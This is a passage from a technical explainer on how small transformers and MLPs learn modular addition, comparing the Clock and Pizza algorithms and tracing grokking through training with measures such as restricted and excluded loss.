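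The shifts $\phi$ are spread fairly evenly around the circle. For frequency 12, they are about 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons. Adding up that many neurons at closely spaced angles is nearly the same as integrating over the angle, and the integral has an exact solution:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}+\phi\big)\Big)\cos(\theta_c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

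The right-hand side is the wave the algorithm needs. Each neuron acts like one strip in an estimate of the area under a curve. Its activation times the wave in its output weights gives the strip's height, and the overall size of its weights gives the width.

This picture yields a guarantee for every input at once. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into two halves,

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \frac{x}{2}+\frac{|x|}{2}$$

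and worked with the half containing $|x|$, because the other half integrates to zero. The slope of the resulting curve never exceeds 2, whatever the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The error of each strip therefore has a limit that depends only on the strip's width and position. Adding up the limits takes one pass over the neurons and covers all 59 × 59 pairs without running any of them.

The true error at the four key frequencies was 3 to 5% of the integral's typical size, and the guaranteed limit was 48 to 70%. A limit of 100% would be no better than assuming that the integral is zero, so the guarantee is informative but far from tight. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in neighbouring strips that partly cancel, which they could not compute efficiently. By the figures in their appendix, the limit for the ReLU as a whole is weaker, between 81% and 95% at three of the frequencies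 and over 100% at frequency 12. The guarantee also covers only the sums over neurons. Yip and colleagues leave to future work a limit on the error in the logits that neglects no terms.

The pattern held in most of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained with different seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and in 27 more, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons were exceptions. Only 78 of the 100 had output angles close to double the input angles at every key frequency.

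The averaging formula above suggests that the logits should shrink when $\cos((\theta_a-\theta_b)/2)$ is close to zero. Waves that shrink in this way explained 86% of the variance in the logits, but plain cosines of $a+b-c$ explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weak extra wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency, which strengthens the right answer where the main wave contributes little. Discarding these small terms and keeping only each neuron's main frequency would therefore give the wrong form for the logits.

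Unlike in these networks, attention in the mainline model varies with the inputs and does some of the multiplying. Its neurons therefore don't start from a plain average, and the integral doesn't apply to it unchanged.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* goes further than Yip and colleagues, claiming a "full mechanistic interpretation" of networks with a single layer of neurons and no attention. It bases this claim on experiments with 512 ReLU neurons that learned the complete addition table modulo 23. The neurons again double their angles, and together they use all 11 available frequencies. Within each frequency, the angles are spread so evenly that the averages of the cosine and sine of $\phi$, $2\phi$, $3\phi$ and $4\phi$ are all close to zero.

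The paper's main proofs replace the ReLU with a square, which makes the mathematics much cleaner. If a neuron squares its input, the product of its activation and its output weight contains only waves in $2\phi$ and $4\phi$ and a part that doesn't depend on $\phi$. When the averages of those waves are zero, the sum over neurons equals the integral exactly, and there is no strip error to limit. What remains is

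$$\tfrac12\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)+\tfrac14\cos(2\theta_a-\theta_c)+\tfrac14\cos(2\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

The sum over all frequencies has its highest peak at the right answer, so the network still answers correctly, but it also has two peaks half as high at $c = 2a$ and $c = 2b$. The paper calls this sum a "flawed indicator function". As a function of $\phi$, a ReLU is a sum of infinitely many waves, so the sum over the network's neurons only approximates the integral. A tight guarantee for ReLU networks still requires a better account of how the errors cancel.

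## Other algorithms that networks learn for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks whose attention heads cannot multiply learn to add using the Pizza algorithm instead of Nanda and colleagues' Clock algorithm. Yip and colleagues later studied a network of this kind, which also learned to add.

"The Clock and the Pizza" compares two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59, using 80% of the pairs, a weight decay of 2 and 20,000 epochs. One network had ordinary attention. In the other, every attention weight was constant, so the heads could only add up what they carried from the two inputs. Both networks learned the task and arranged the numbers on circles in their embeddings.

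### From the midpoint to the answer

The Clock multiplies the coordinates of the points for $a$ and $b$, which gives a new point on the circle at the angle $\theta_a+\theta_b$. The Pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle:

$$\tfrac12(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\Big)$$

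The two points are the ends of a chord. The chord's midpoint lies on the line that bisects the angle between the ends, and this line depends only on $a+b$. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends only on $a-b$, and it shrinks as the ends move further apart.

Input pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. If two sums differ by P, their half-angles differ by a whole number of half turns, so their midpoints lie either on the same side of the centre or on opposite sides. The region closest to each answer's line is a pair of opposite slices, which gives the Pizza algorithm its name.

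The network still has to double the half-angle $t=(\theta_a+\theta_b)/2$. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Their recipe uses the approximation

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

which is exact at every eighth of a turn and never off by more than 0.17. Applied to the midpoint's two coordinates, it gives a multiple of $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)$. Applied to axes rotated by 45°, it gives the same multiple of $\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)$. The comparison with each candidate $c$ then works as in the Clock, and the logit is

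$$\Big|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

The Clock's logit is the same expression without the first factor. Trained networks use many more neurons than the recipe needs. In one network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44 neurons worked on a single circle, and their weighted sum closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle.

### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

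For the sum 100 + 50 modulo 113, the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the unit circle at frequency 14 is at 105.1°, half the angle of the answer 37, and 0.82 from the centre. The numbers 77 and 73 have the same sum, but their points are 178.4° apart, so their midpoint is only 0.014 from the centre. At this frequency, the Pizza algorithm therefore gives almost the same logit to every answer for 77 + 73, and a little noise can change which answer has the highest logit.

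Using several frequencies helps because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually closer together on another. The table gives the midpoint's distance from the centre at the mainline model's five frequencies.

| Pair | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 50 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 3.02 |
| 77 + 73 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 1.82 |

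With equal weights, the sum is the score a Pizza gives the right answer, whereas a Clock would give it 5 for every pair. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect by deleting all but a few circles from the embedding. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the ordinary network got 100% with three.

The constant-attention network also had a second set of circles, at twice the frequencies of the main ones. At double the frequency, the midpoint is

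$$\cos(\theta_a-\theta_b)\,\big(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b),\ \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\big)$$

so it needs no further doubling. The network subtracts this "accompanying Pizza" from the logits. That helps the right answer most when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other, exactly where the main circle fails. It works against the right answer when $a=b$, but there the main circle is at its strongest. These extra circles mattered little by the end of training, since the network still got 99.7% of pairs right without them. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the circles form early to cover the main circles' weakness and that weight decay then shrinks them.

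### Two diagnostic measures

Zhong and colleagues use two measures to sort networks automatically. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings $E_a$ and $E_b$:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\text{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

Here $Q_{abc}$ is the logit for $c$, sim is the cosine similarity, and $S$ is a random set of 100 triples. A Pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the measure is close to 1. In a Clock, the effect of changing $a$'s point depends on where $b$'s point is, and changing one point generally has a different effect from changing the other.

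*Distance irrelevance* is the standard deviation of the correct answers' logits among input pairs with the same $a-b$, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation of these logits over all pairs. It is close to 0 when $a-b$ largely determines the logit, as in a Pizza.

| Measure | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
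| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

They also isolated each circle in the constant-attention network and compared its logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained at least 99.18% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%.

### Varying the amount of attention

To see what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention in varying proportions. They replaced each head's attention matrix $M$ with

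$$\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones and $\alpha$, the attention rate, runs from 0 to 1. Among networks with circular embeddings, those with low rates were mostly Pizzas and those with high rates mostly Clocks, with a sharp change between them. In wider networks the change came at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does less for attention, because an attention weight is a single number however wide the network is.

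Full attention doesn't guarantee that a network learns a Clock. "The Clock and the Pizza" reports a network with full attention, trained after several tries at a width of 1,024, that had a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza by both measures.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. The others arranged numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later study.

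### Which algorithm the mainline model uses

These results weaken the 2023 paper's conclusion that every generalising network trained with weight decay uses "some variation" of Fourier multiplication. The conclusion is false if "variation" covers only methods that multiply the coordinates as the Clock does. It could still be defended if the term covers any method that puts numbers on circles and scores answers with $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, but even this broader definition does not account for Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks.

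Nanda and colleagues' cosine fits can't separate the algorithms, because a Pizza's logits are plain cosines multiplied by a factor that is never negative. Fitting cosines to them replaces this factor with its average. Across all differences, $|\cos(x/2)|$ averages $2/\pi$ and its square averages ½, so the cosines explain

$$\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2}=\frac{8}{\pi^2}\approx 0.81$$

of the variance at each frequency. Sager and colleagues found the same figure when they fitted the trigonometric basis to artificial Pizza logits, and again when they fitted the Pizza's formula to artificial Clock logits.

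The networks that Sager and colleagues trained show that a poor fit is equally uninformative. When they used backpropagation with Adam, cosines explained only 57% of the variance, less than in a perfect Pizza. But adding the Pizza's terms to the fit raised this share by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 for an artificial Pizza, and distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. Sager and colleagues conclude that none of their learning rules produced a Pizza. This may be because their networks receive $a$ and $b$ side by side. Zhong and colleagues also found very high distance irrelevance in most one-layer networks that joined the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them.

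By this standard, the weaker cosine fits in Nanda and colleagues' two-layer and dropout networks don't identify an algorithm. The mainline model's 95% is too high for a pure Pizza algorithm. It doesn't show that the network uses the Clock algorithm, though, because plain cosines explained 98% of the logits' variance in Yip and colleagues' network, whose neurons could only start from the midpoint.

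Zhong and colleagues classify networks like the mainline model as Clocks, on the evidence of their own networks modulo 59. The mainline model's internal parts suggest a mixture:

- Heads 1 and 3 together carry out the Pizza's first step, the plain sum, and the neurons receive little else at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.
- Heads 0 and 2 multiply waves at frequencies 35 and 52, as the Clock requires, but they also pass on the average of the two points. By the fitted attention values, the wave in $a+b$ that leaves these heads is about 0.6 times as strong as the wave in each single input.
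- A single wave in $a+b$ fits the neuron sums less closely at frequency 14, where the neurons do the multiplying, than at frequency 52, where head 2 helps.

The embedding contains frequency 31, but no cluster of neurons uses it. This may be another trace of the Pizza algorithm. Doubling frequency 41 gives 82, which modulo 113 is the same frequency as 31 (113 − 82 = 31), so an accompanying circle for frequency 41 would be at frequency 31. The match could be a coincidence, since about one in ten of the unused frequencies is double a key frequency. One could test the idea by deleting frequency 31 from the embedding and checking whether performance drops most on pairs opposite each other at frequency 41.

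Zhong and colleagues allow for hybrid networks, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. "Clock" fairly describes the mainline model's output, but for three of its five frequencies the model appears to compute that output by a method closer to the Pizza.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

If one network can mix the two methods, they may be versions of the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues this using the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders from dividing by those numbers determine the answer. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so an answer from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset. If the remainders are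 3 and 10, the only number in both cosets is 10.

Because 113 is prime, it has no useful cosets, so the paper proposes approximate ones. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so an approximate coset around 37 is 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53. A neuron at that frequency is active on such a group, and neurons at other frequencies are active on other groups containing 37, so together they single out 37. This is the Clock's constructive interference, described in terms of overlapping sets.

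The theory assumes "simple" neurons, whose input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ at the same frequency. To test this, the paper fitted waves to neurons in ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers. The simple form fitted first-layer neurons well in every architecture, and over a wide range of settings the networks kept 100% accuracy when the fitted waves replaced the neurons. Fitting the later layers of transformers also required waves in $a+b$.

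The experiments modulo 66, which has exact cosets, are more ambiguous. The networks preferred frequencies that divide 66, but in earlier experiments on composite moduli, networks often had only one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that matched no exact coset. Neurons behaved alike whether or not their frequency matched an exact coset, which led to the approximate version of the theorem.

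This account unifies the Clock and the Pizza by describing them at a level that leaves out their differences. It doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, who asked how networks combine the two inputs. It is probably most useful for explaining why networks with different internals need similar numbers of frequencies.

### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that networks with ordinary and constant attention use the same algorithm. They examine the inputs to a whole cluster of neurons. If each neuron in the cluster has the input

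$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R)$$

then the cluster can take only two shapes. When the two shifts are equal in every neuron, two coordinates describe all the inputs, and these are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the points fill a disc. When the shifts are independent, the cluster needs four coordinates, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A Clock would need the points to lie on a circle, which this formula doesn't allow.

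Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of a Clock and a Pizza. In the clusters they plotted, two coordinates explained more than 99% of the variance in both networks, and the points formed the same disc. They also trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and recorded which input pair $(a, b)$ activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these pairs lay mostly near $a=b$, as expected if the shifts are equal. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the distributions for the two kinds of attention were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while those for networks that joined the embeddings end to end were 0.17 to 0.21 away from both. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

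That goes further than their evidence, because the formula for the neurons' inputs leaves out products of waves in $a$ and $b$. The proof is therefore evidence against a Clock only if real neurons fit the formula. Most do, but an appendix reports that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain waves in $a+b$, and it describes attention as a weak source of nonlinearity. Heads 0 and 2 of the mainline model, for example, multiply waves in $a$ and $b$.

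They also recomputed the two diagnostic measures using every triple instead of a sample. Some networks with ordinary and constant attention overlapped on both measures, so neither measure always tells them apart. But the distributions for the two kinds of attention were 0.77 apart on gradient symmetricity, a difference they label very strong in their own table, and 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance. The 0.77 gap does not fit their summary that the two kinds are very close under all metrics.

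Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups examine different stages of the computation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare what enters the neurons, while Zhong and colleagues compare how the logits respond to the inputs. A fairly weak product from attention could change that response. The disc is good evidence that with ordinary attention, the neurons often do most of the multiplying, but it doesn't show that attention contributes nothing.

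### Why particular frequencies win

Neither side of this dispute explains why a network learns the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 instead of some other set. The key frequencies differ between seeds, so the random starting weights must matter. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how those weights influence which frequency a single neuron learns in a network without attention.

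A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency, each with a size and a shift in the input weights and another in the output weights. Since training ends with the output shift $\psi$ at twice the input shift $\phi$, the mismatch at the start is

$$D=2\phi-\psi$$

The size of a frequency grows at a rate governed by $\cos D$, while the mismatch $D$ shrinks towards zero at a rate governed by $\sin D$. Frequencies that start out well aligned therefore grow sooner, and growth speeds up as the weights get larger. The frequency with a large starting size and a small mismatch outgrows the others and takes over the neuron. The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism, because each frequency's starting values are its ticket.

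The proof covers the early stage of training for networks with small starting weights and neurons that square their input. To justify using the square, the paper took a network trained with ReLU and replaced the ReLU with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power, but fell to about 4% (chance for P = 23) with $x$ or $x^3$. The network evidently relies on the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as the Pizza algorithm does.

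The Pizza's weakness appears here too. Each neuron's contribution to the logits has the factor

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(\theta_a-\theta_b)$$

The last term produces the false peaks in the paper's "flawed indicator function", so using every frequency does not remove the dependence on $a-b$.

The lottery explains which frequency each neuron ends up with, but not why a whole network uses so few. In the paper's network, each of the 11 frequencies won in at least one neuron, while the mainline model uses only five of 56 possible frequencies.

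*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn every frequency, and that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number to a handful. The paper does not establish why. One possibility is that neurons sharing an embedding no longer learn their frequencies independently. Once a few neurons strengthen a frequency in the embedding, every other neuron would receive a stronger signal at that frequency, while weight decay would shrink the frequencies that few neurons use.

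## Following the circuit through training

Around epoch 10,000, the mainline model goes from failing on held-back pairs to getting nearly all of them right. Nanda and colleagues had saved copies of the model throughout training. Once they knew which waves the finished model uses, they could measure how much each earlier copy already relied on them.

### Measures that move before the jump

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of a progress measure, a quantity that changes more smoothly than the network's behaviour, moves before an abrupt change in that behaviour, and is causally linked to the change. Smoothness alone is not enough. Nanda and colleagues give the example of large language models, whose scores on many benchmarks jump abruptly as the models grow. The models' cross-entropy loss falls smoothly but doesn't explain the jumps.

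Barak and colleagues arrived at their measure through theory. They studied sparse parity, where a network must decide whether a hidden subset of its input bits contains an odd number of 1s. They proved that training amplifies one particular mechanism, then defined a measure for it heuristically. Nanda and colleagues had no such proof, so they reverse-engineered a trained network and turned its mechanism into something they could measure on every copy saved during training. Their approach requires a network that has already learned to generalize. Theory can show what to measure before anyone trains a network, but only for tasks simple enough for a proof.

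### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues tested the finished network by taking the Fourier transform of its logits and deleting chosen terms. For both of the main measures, they repeat this test on every copy of the network saved during training.

To compute the *restricted loss*, they keep the constant term and the 20 terms that make up $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies, set everything else to zero, transform back, and compute the loss. The result shows how well that copy of the network would do with only the general algorithm's output. In the forum post, Nanda used a very similar measure called "trig loss". Its values on the training and test pairs were almost identical, as one would expect if the kept terms contain nothing memorised.

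For the *excluded loss*, they instead delete the key frequencies, keep the rest, and compute the loss on the training pairs only. A memorised table should be spread over all 12,769 terms, so deleting about 20 of them should barely change the loss. A network that adds with the key frequencies should lose nearly all its performance.

The excluded loss would reveal little on test data, because before the jump the network gets test pairs wrong with or without the key frequencies. The network gets the training pairs right from early on, and on those pairs the excluded loss can show whether the reason it gets them right changes.

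Nanda noted in a footnote to the forum post that the excluded loss depends partly on test data. Only training pairs enter the final average, but the strength of each wave is fitted to the logits of all the pairs. He thought that fitting to the training logits alone would probably work. The fit uses the network's outputs on the test pairs, not the right answers, so the overlap isn't a problem when the measure only describes a run. It would matter if someone trained a network on the excluded loss, an experiment the post suggests, because the test pairs would then influence the weights.

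### Sparsity and the size of the weights

Nanda and colleagues tracked two cruder quantities as well. One is the Gini coefficient of the embedding $W_E$ and the neuron-logit map $W_L$ in the Fourier basis. If $x_1 \le \dots \le x_n$ are the strengths of the waves in a matrix, in increasing order, the standard formula is

$$G = 1-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}\cdot\frac{n-i+\tfrac12}{n}$$

If $m$ of the $n$ waves are equally strong and the others are absent, the Gini coefficient is $1-m/n$, so five frequencies out of 56 would score 0.91. Unlike the two losses, it can be computed without knowing which frequencies the network will end up with, but it still requires knowing that the Fourier basis is the right one to use.

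The other quantity is the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay pushes down throughout training.

### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues used these curves to divide the mainline run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
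| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

During memorisation, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies.

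Circuit formation isn't visible in the training loss or the test loss. But the excluded loss climbs steadily, which means the network's answers on the training pairs depend more and more on the waves. Nanda and colleagues also fitted the five cosines of $a+b-c$ to the logits of each copy, and the coefficients grew smoothly. Nanda wrote in the post that he was surprised a network could move between two methods while its performance on the training data stayed good.

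In the forum post, Nanda also gives suggestive evidence that the MLP does most of the memorising. Between about epochs 1,000 and 3,000, the MLP's weights shrink until they are about as large as those of the other matrices. A network that multiplies two matrices $M$ and $N$ can double one and halve the other without changing its output, but weight decay penalises the total $\lVert M\rVert^2+\lVert N\rVert^2$, which is smallest when the two are equal in size. The MLP's weights had therefore grown out of proportion during memorisation, when weight decay had little influence.

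In cleanup, the weights shrink quickly, the two matrices become sparse in the Fourier basis, and the test loss finally drops. Some memorisation remains. The forum post notes that the training loss is still below the test loss at the end, while the trig loss is the same on training and test pairs, so whatever makes the model do better on the training pairs must lie outside the key waves.

The other four networks with the same settings went through the same phases. All five had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each. In a two-layer network, excluded loss also changed fairly smoothly before grokking.

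### Why test accuracy jumps in cleanup

Test accuracy stays low through 8,000 epochs of circuit formation because the memorised part of the network still adds to the logits on pairs outside the training set. Its contribution there is in effect noise, and the general algorithm's output has to stand out above that noise before the network gives the right answer.

A simplified calculation shows how this turns gradual change into a jump. Suppose the waves raise the right answer's logit by $S$, and the memorising part adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the 113 logits.

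| $S/\sigma$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.9% | 8% | 31% | 66% | 91% | 99% |

Accuracy barely moves while the ratio climbs from 0 to 1, then makes most of its rise between 1 and 4. If the ratio is 2 and the noise halves, accuracy rises from 31% to 91% with no improvement in the circuit. The real noise may not be random in this way, but Nanda and colleagues found the pattern that the calculation suggests. When they kept only the key frequencies in each saved copy of the network, accuracy during training was higher than the full network's. The circuit could already generalise, but noise that the network had not yet removed lowered the full network's accuracy.

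The paper slightly overstates its evidence when it concludes that the jump comes after the network has learned the generalising mechanism. The restricted loss keeps falling throughout cleanup, and its curve bends just as grokking begins. The forum post instead describes five overlapping stages. In its account, the general circuit develops rapidly between about epochs 8,000 and 12,000, cleanup runs from 9,000 to 13,000, and test loss drops slightly after trig loss. The post's account seems to fit the data better, because a usable circuit exists well before the jump, but the signal still grows and the noise shrinks during it.

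### The random walk

Millidge proposed that a network that has memorised its training data drifts at random until it reaches a region that generalises. If so, the internal measures should show no trend before the jump. Instead, they show a steady trend for about 8,000 epochs, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network did not find its solution by chance. The curves do rule out a long random search that ends in a chance discovery near epoch 10,000.

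Luck may still play a part at the very beginning of training. Nanda's preferred explanation draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a network's random starting weights already contain rough versions of useful circuits, which training then strengthens. In the comments under Nanda and Lieberum's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said he was not sure how this differed from a random walk, since in both cases progress speeds up once weak versions of all the parts are in place. Nanda agreed that the two are hard to tell apart, because a circuit present at the start looks much like one that formed by chance within the first 200 steps.

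His favourite evidence for the lottery ticket idea was a video by Eric Michaud, one of Liu's co-authors. Michaud took the two directions in which the trained embedding forms a circle and plotted the untrained embedding along them. The result already looked roughly circular, though this is a judgement by eye from one plot. The later analysis of how frequencies compete within single neurons, described in the previous section, supports the idea more strongly, at least for networks without attention.

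### Why the network switches

Nanda and colleagues speculate that grokking results from a combination of limited data, regularisation, and a general solution that is hard to reach.

The argument about data builds on their explanation of the sweeps over training shares, which was that memorising needs larger weights as the data grows but the general rule does not. Above some amount of data, the general rule needs smaller weights than memorising. Just above that amount the difference is small, so training favours the general rule only slightly.

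Nanda and colleagues also tested the argument on three other tasks:

- For five-digit addition, a one-layer transformer that saw new random numbers at every step showed no grokking. With $10^{10}$ possible pairs it almost never met the same one twice, so it had nothing to memorise. A network limited to 700 examples memorised them first and generalised later. Nanda had found the number 700 by trial and error.
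- On sequences with a repeated stretch, where the network must predict the repeated part, it grokked when it had only 512 examples and not when it had an unlimited supply.
- The result was the same, again with 512 examples, when the network had to pick out the one number in a sequence that was 10 or more.

With unlimited data, the loss still fell abruptly in all three tasks. In five-digit addition, there was a separate drop for each of the six digits of the answer. Abrupt learning evidently doesn't depend on memorising first, but limited data adds the long delay.

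#### Parts that help only together

Nanda and colleagues attribute the abruptness to the way a circuit's parts depend on each other. Waves in the embedding are useless until the later layers multiply them and the output matrix compares the result with each candidate answer. If a circuit's output is a product $uv$, the slope of the loss with respect to $u$ is proportional to $v$, and vice versa. Both parts therefore grow slowly while they are weak, and each speeds up the other's growth as it improves. The researchers argue that memorising comes first because it needs no such coordination.

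This leaves open how a circuit starts to form when none of its parts helps alone. Nanda and colleagues considered the lottery ticket, the random walk, and an explanation modelled on evolution, in which each part is useful for something else before the whole exists, as a light-sensitive membrane is useful before there is an eye. The repeated-sequence task counts against the evolutionary explanation as a full answer. Continuing a repeated sequence takes two attention heads. The first passes information about each token to the token after it, and the second uses this to find the earlier copy and predict what followed. In a random sequence, knowing the previous token doesn't by itself help predict the next one, so the first head can't lower the loss without the second. Networks learn the circuit anyway. Nanda and colleagues think the lottery ticket explains most of this, though they suspect that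 all three contribute.

#### The pull of small weights

By the end of memorisation, the push towards lower loss and the push towards smaller weights balance, and the training loss levels off. The network can still reduce both the loss and the weights by finding a more efficient way to get the same answers. Nanda's example is that using the fact that $a+b=b+a$ would halve the table to be memorised. Each regularity the network uses lets it manage with smaller weights, so it moves gradually from the table towards the rule. Once the rule is good enough, the remaining table adds more to the weight penalty than it takes off the loss, and weight decay removes it.

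A commenter on Nanda and Lieberum's post, dsj, tried to capture this in a model with 101 weights. Setting the first 100 weights to 1 memorises 100 examples, and setting only the last weight to 1 solves them all with a general rule. The squared weights add up to 100 for memorising and 1 for the rule, and the mixture that fits the data with the smallest sum takes 100/101 of each answer from the rule. Adam moves every weight at the same speed, so it first reaches an even split between memorising and the rule. dsj expected weight decay to then move the network towards the rule, which would have made grokking a product of AdamW.

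In January 2023, dsj withdrew the argument. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by that gradient's past size, so the loss counteracts weight decay equally strongly on all 101 weights, and full-batch AdamW treated the general weight like the others. With random batches of 10 examples, the memorising weights did end up smaller, but this happened from the start rather than after a delay. So AdamW doesn't automatically find the solution with the smallest sum of squares. The toy model also leaves out the composition of parts, which Nanda and colleagues consider essential, so its failure to grok is weak evidence against their explanation.

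### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo also raised a harder problem for the explanation. While the general circuit is still weak, strengthening it requires larger weights, which weight decay opposes. The network could compensate by weakening its memorised answers, but then the training loss should rise, because the general circuit can't yet replace them. On this reasoning, the circuit should never become strong.

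Nanda replied that the network does seem to do both at once, which he found very surprising. The excluded loss rises smoothly, so the training answers start to depend on the general circuit long before the jump. He guessed the memorising weights shrink at the same time, but said he hadn't looked closely enough to be confident.

His reply shows that the general circuit takes over from the memorised one, but it doesn't explain why this helps. Part of the reason is that the two circuits' logits add up, so the general circuit can contribute before it can solve the task by itself. If it raises the right answer's lead by 0.1, the memorised circuit can contribute 0.1 less and the loss stays the same. The exchange helps if it reduces the overall size of the weights.

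That depends on how many weights a circuit multiplies together. If a circuit's contribution $g$ is a product of $L$ weights of equal size, its squared weights grow in proportion to $g^{2/L}$. The table describes a network that relies entirely on memorising, then shifts a tenth of the work to a general circuit with the same total squared weight at full strength. It gives the increase in the general circuit's squared weights and the decrease in the memorising circuit's, as fractions of the memorising circuit's original total.

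| Weights multiplied together | Cost of the new circuit | Saving on the old one |
|---|---|---|
| $L=1$ | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| $L=3$ | 0.215 | 0.068 |

With $L=1$, the exchange lowers the weight-decay penalty from the start, and Kokotajlo's problem disappears. With $L=3$, it lowers the penalty only if the general circuit's penalty at full strength is at most about a third of the memorizing circuit's, or about a seventh for a shift of 1%. His objection therefore has force for circuits whose parts help only together, especially when the circuit is weakest. A rough circuit already present in the starting weights would get the network past this weakest stage. So would the early period when training loss falls quickly, because weight decay then has little influence and anything that helps can grow.

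Another commenter, Ben, suggested that the network might look up the pairs it knows and keep a separate guess for all the others, with the guess improving unnoticed until it makes the lookup unnecessary. Nanda doubted this because he thinks of memorisation as one messy curve fitted to all the data, not a list of stored pairs. The excluded loss is also evidence against Ben's idea. If the waves served only as a fallback for unseen pairs, deleting them would not affect the training answers, but the damage to those answers grows for thousands of epochs.

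### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, derived testable predictions from this kind of explanation. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. In their account, a network groks if it can learn both a memorising and a generalising circuit, and the generalising one is more efficient but slower to learn. Since only the memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, they predict a critical training set size at which the two are equally efficient.

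If so, a network that has already grokked should be able to lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues continued training grokked networks on datasets below the critical size, where memorising is more efficient again. Test accuracy fell from perfect to low, which they call *ungrokking*. Near the critical size, where neither circuit has a clear advantage, they predicted and found *semi-grokking*, in which a network generalises after the usual delay but reaches only partial test accuracy.

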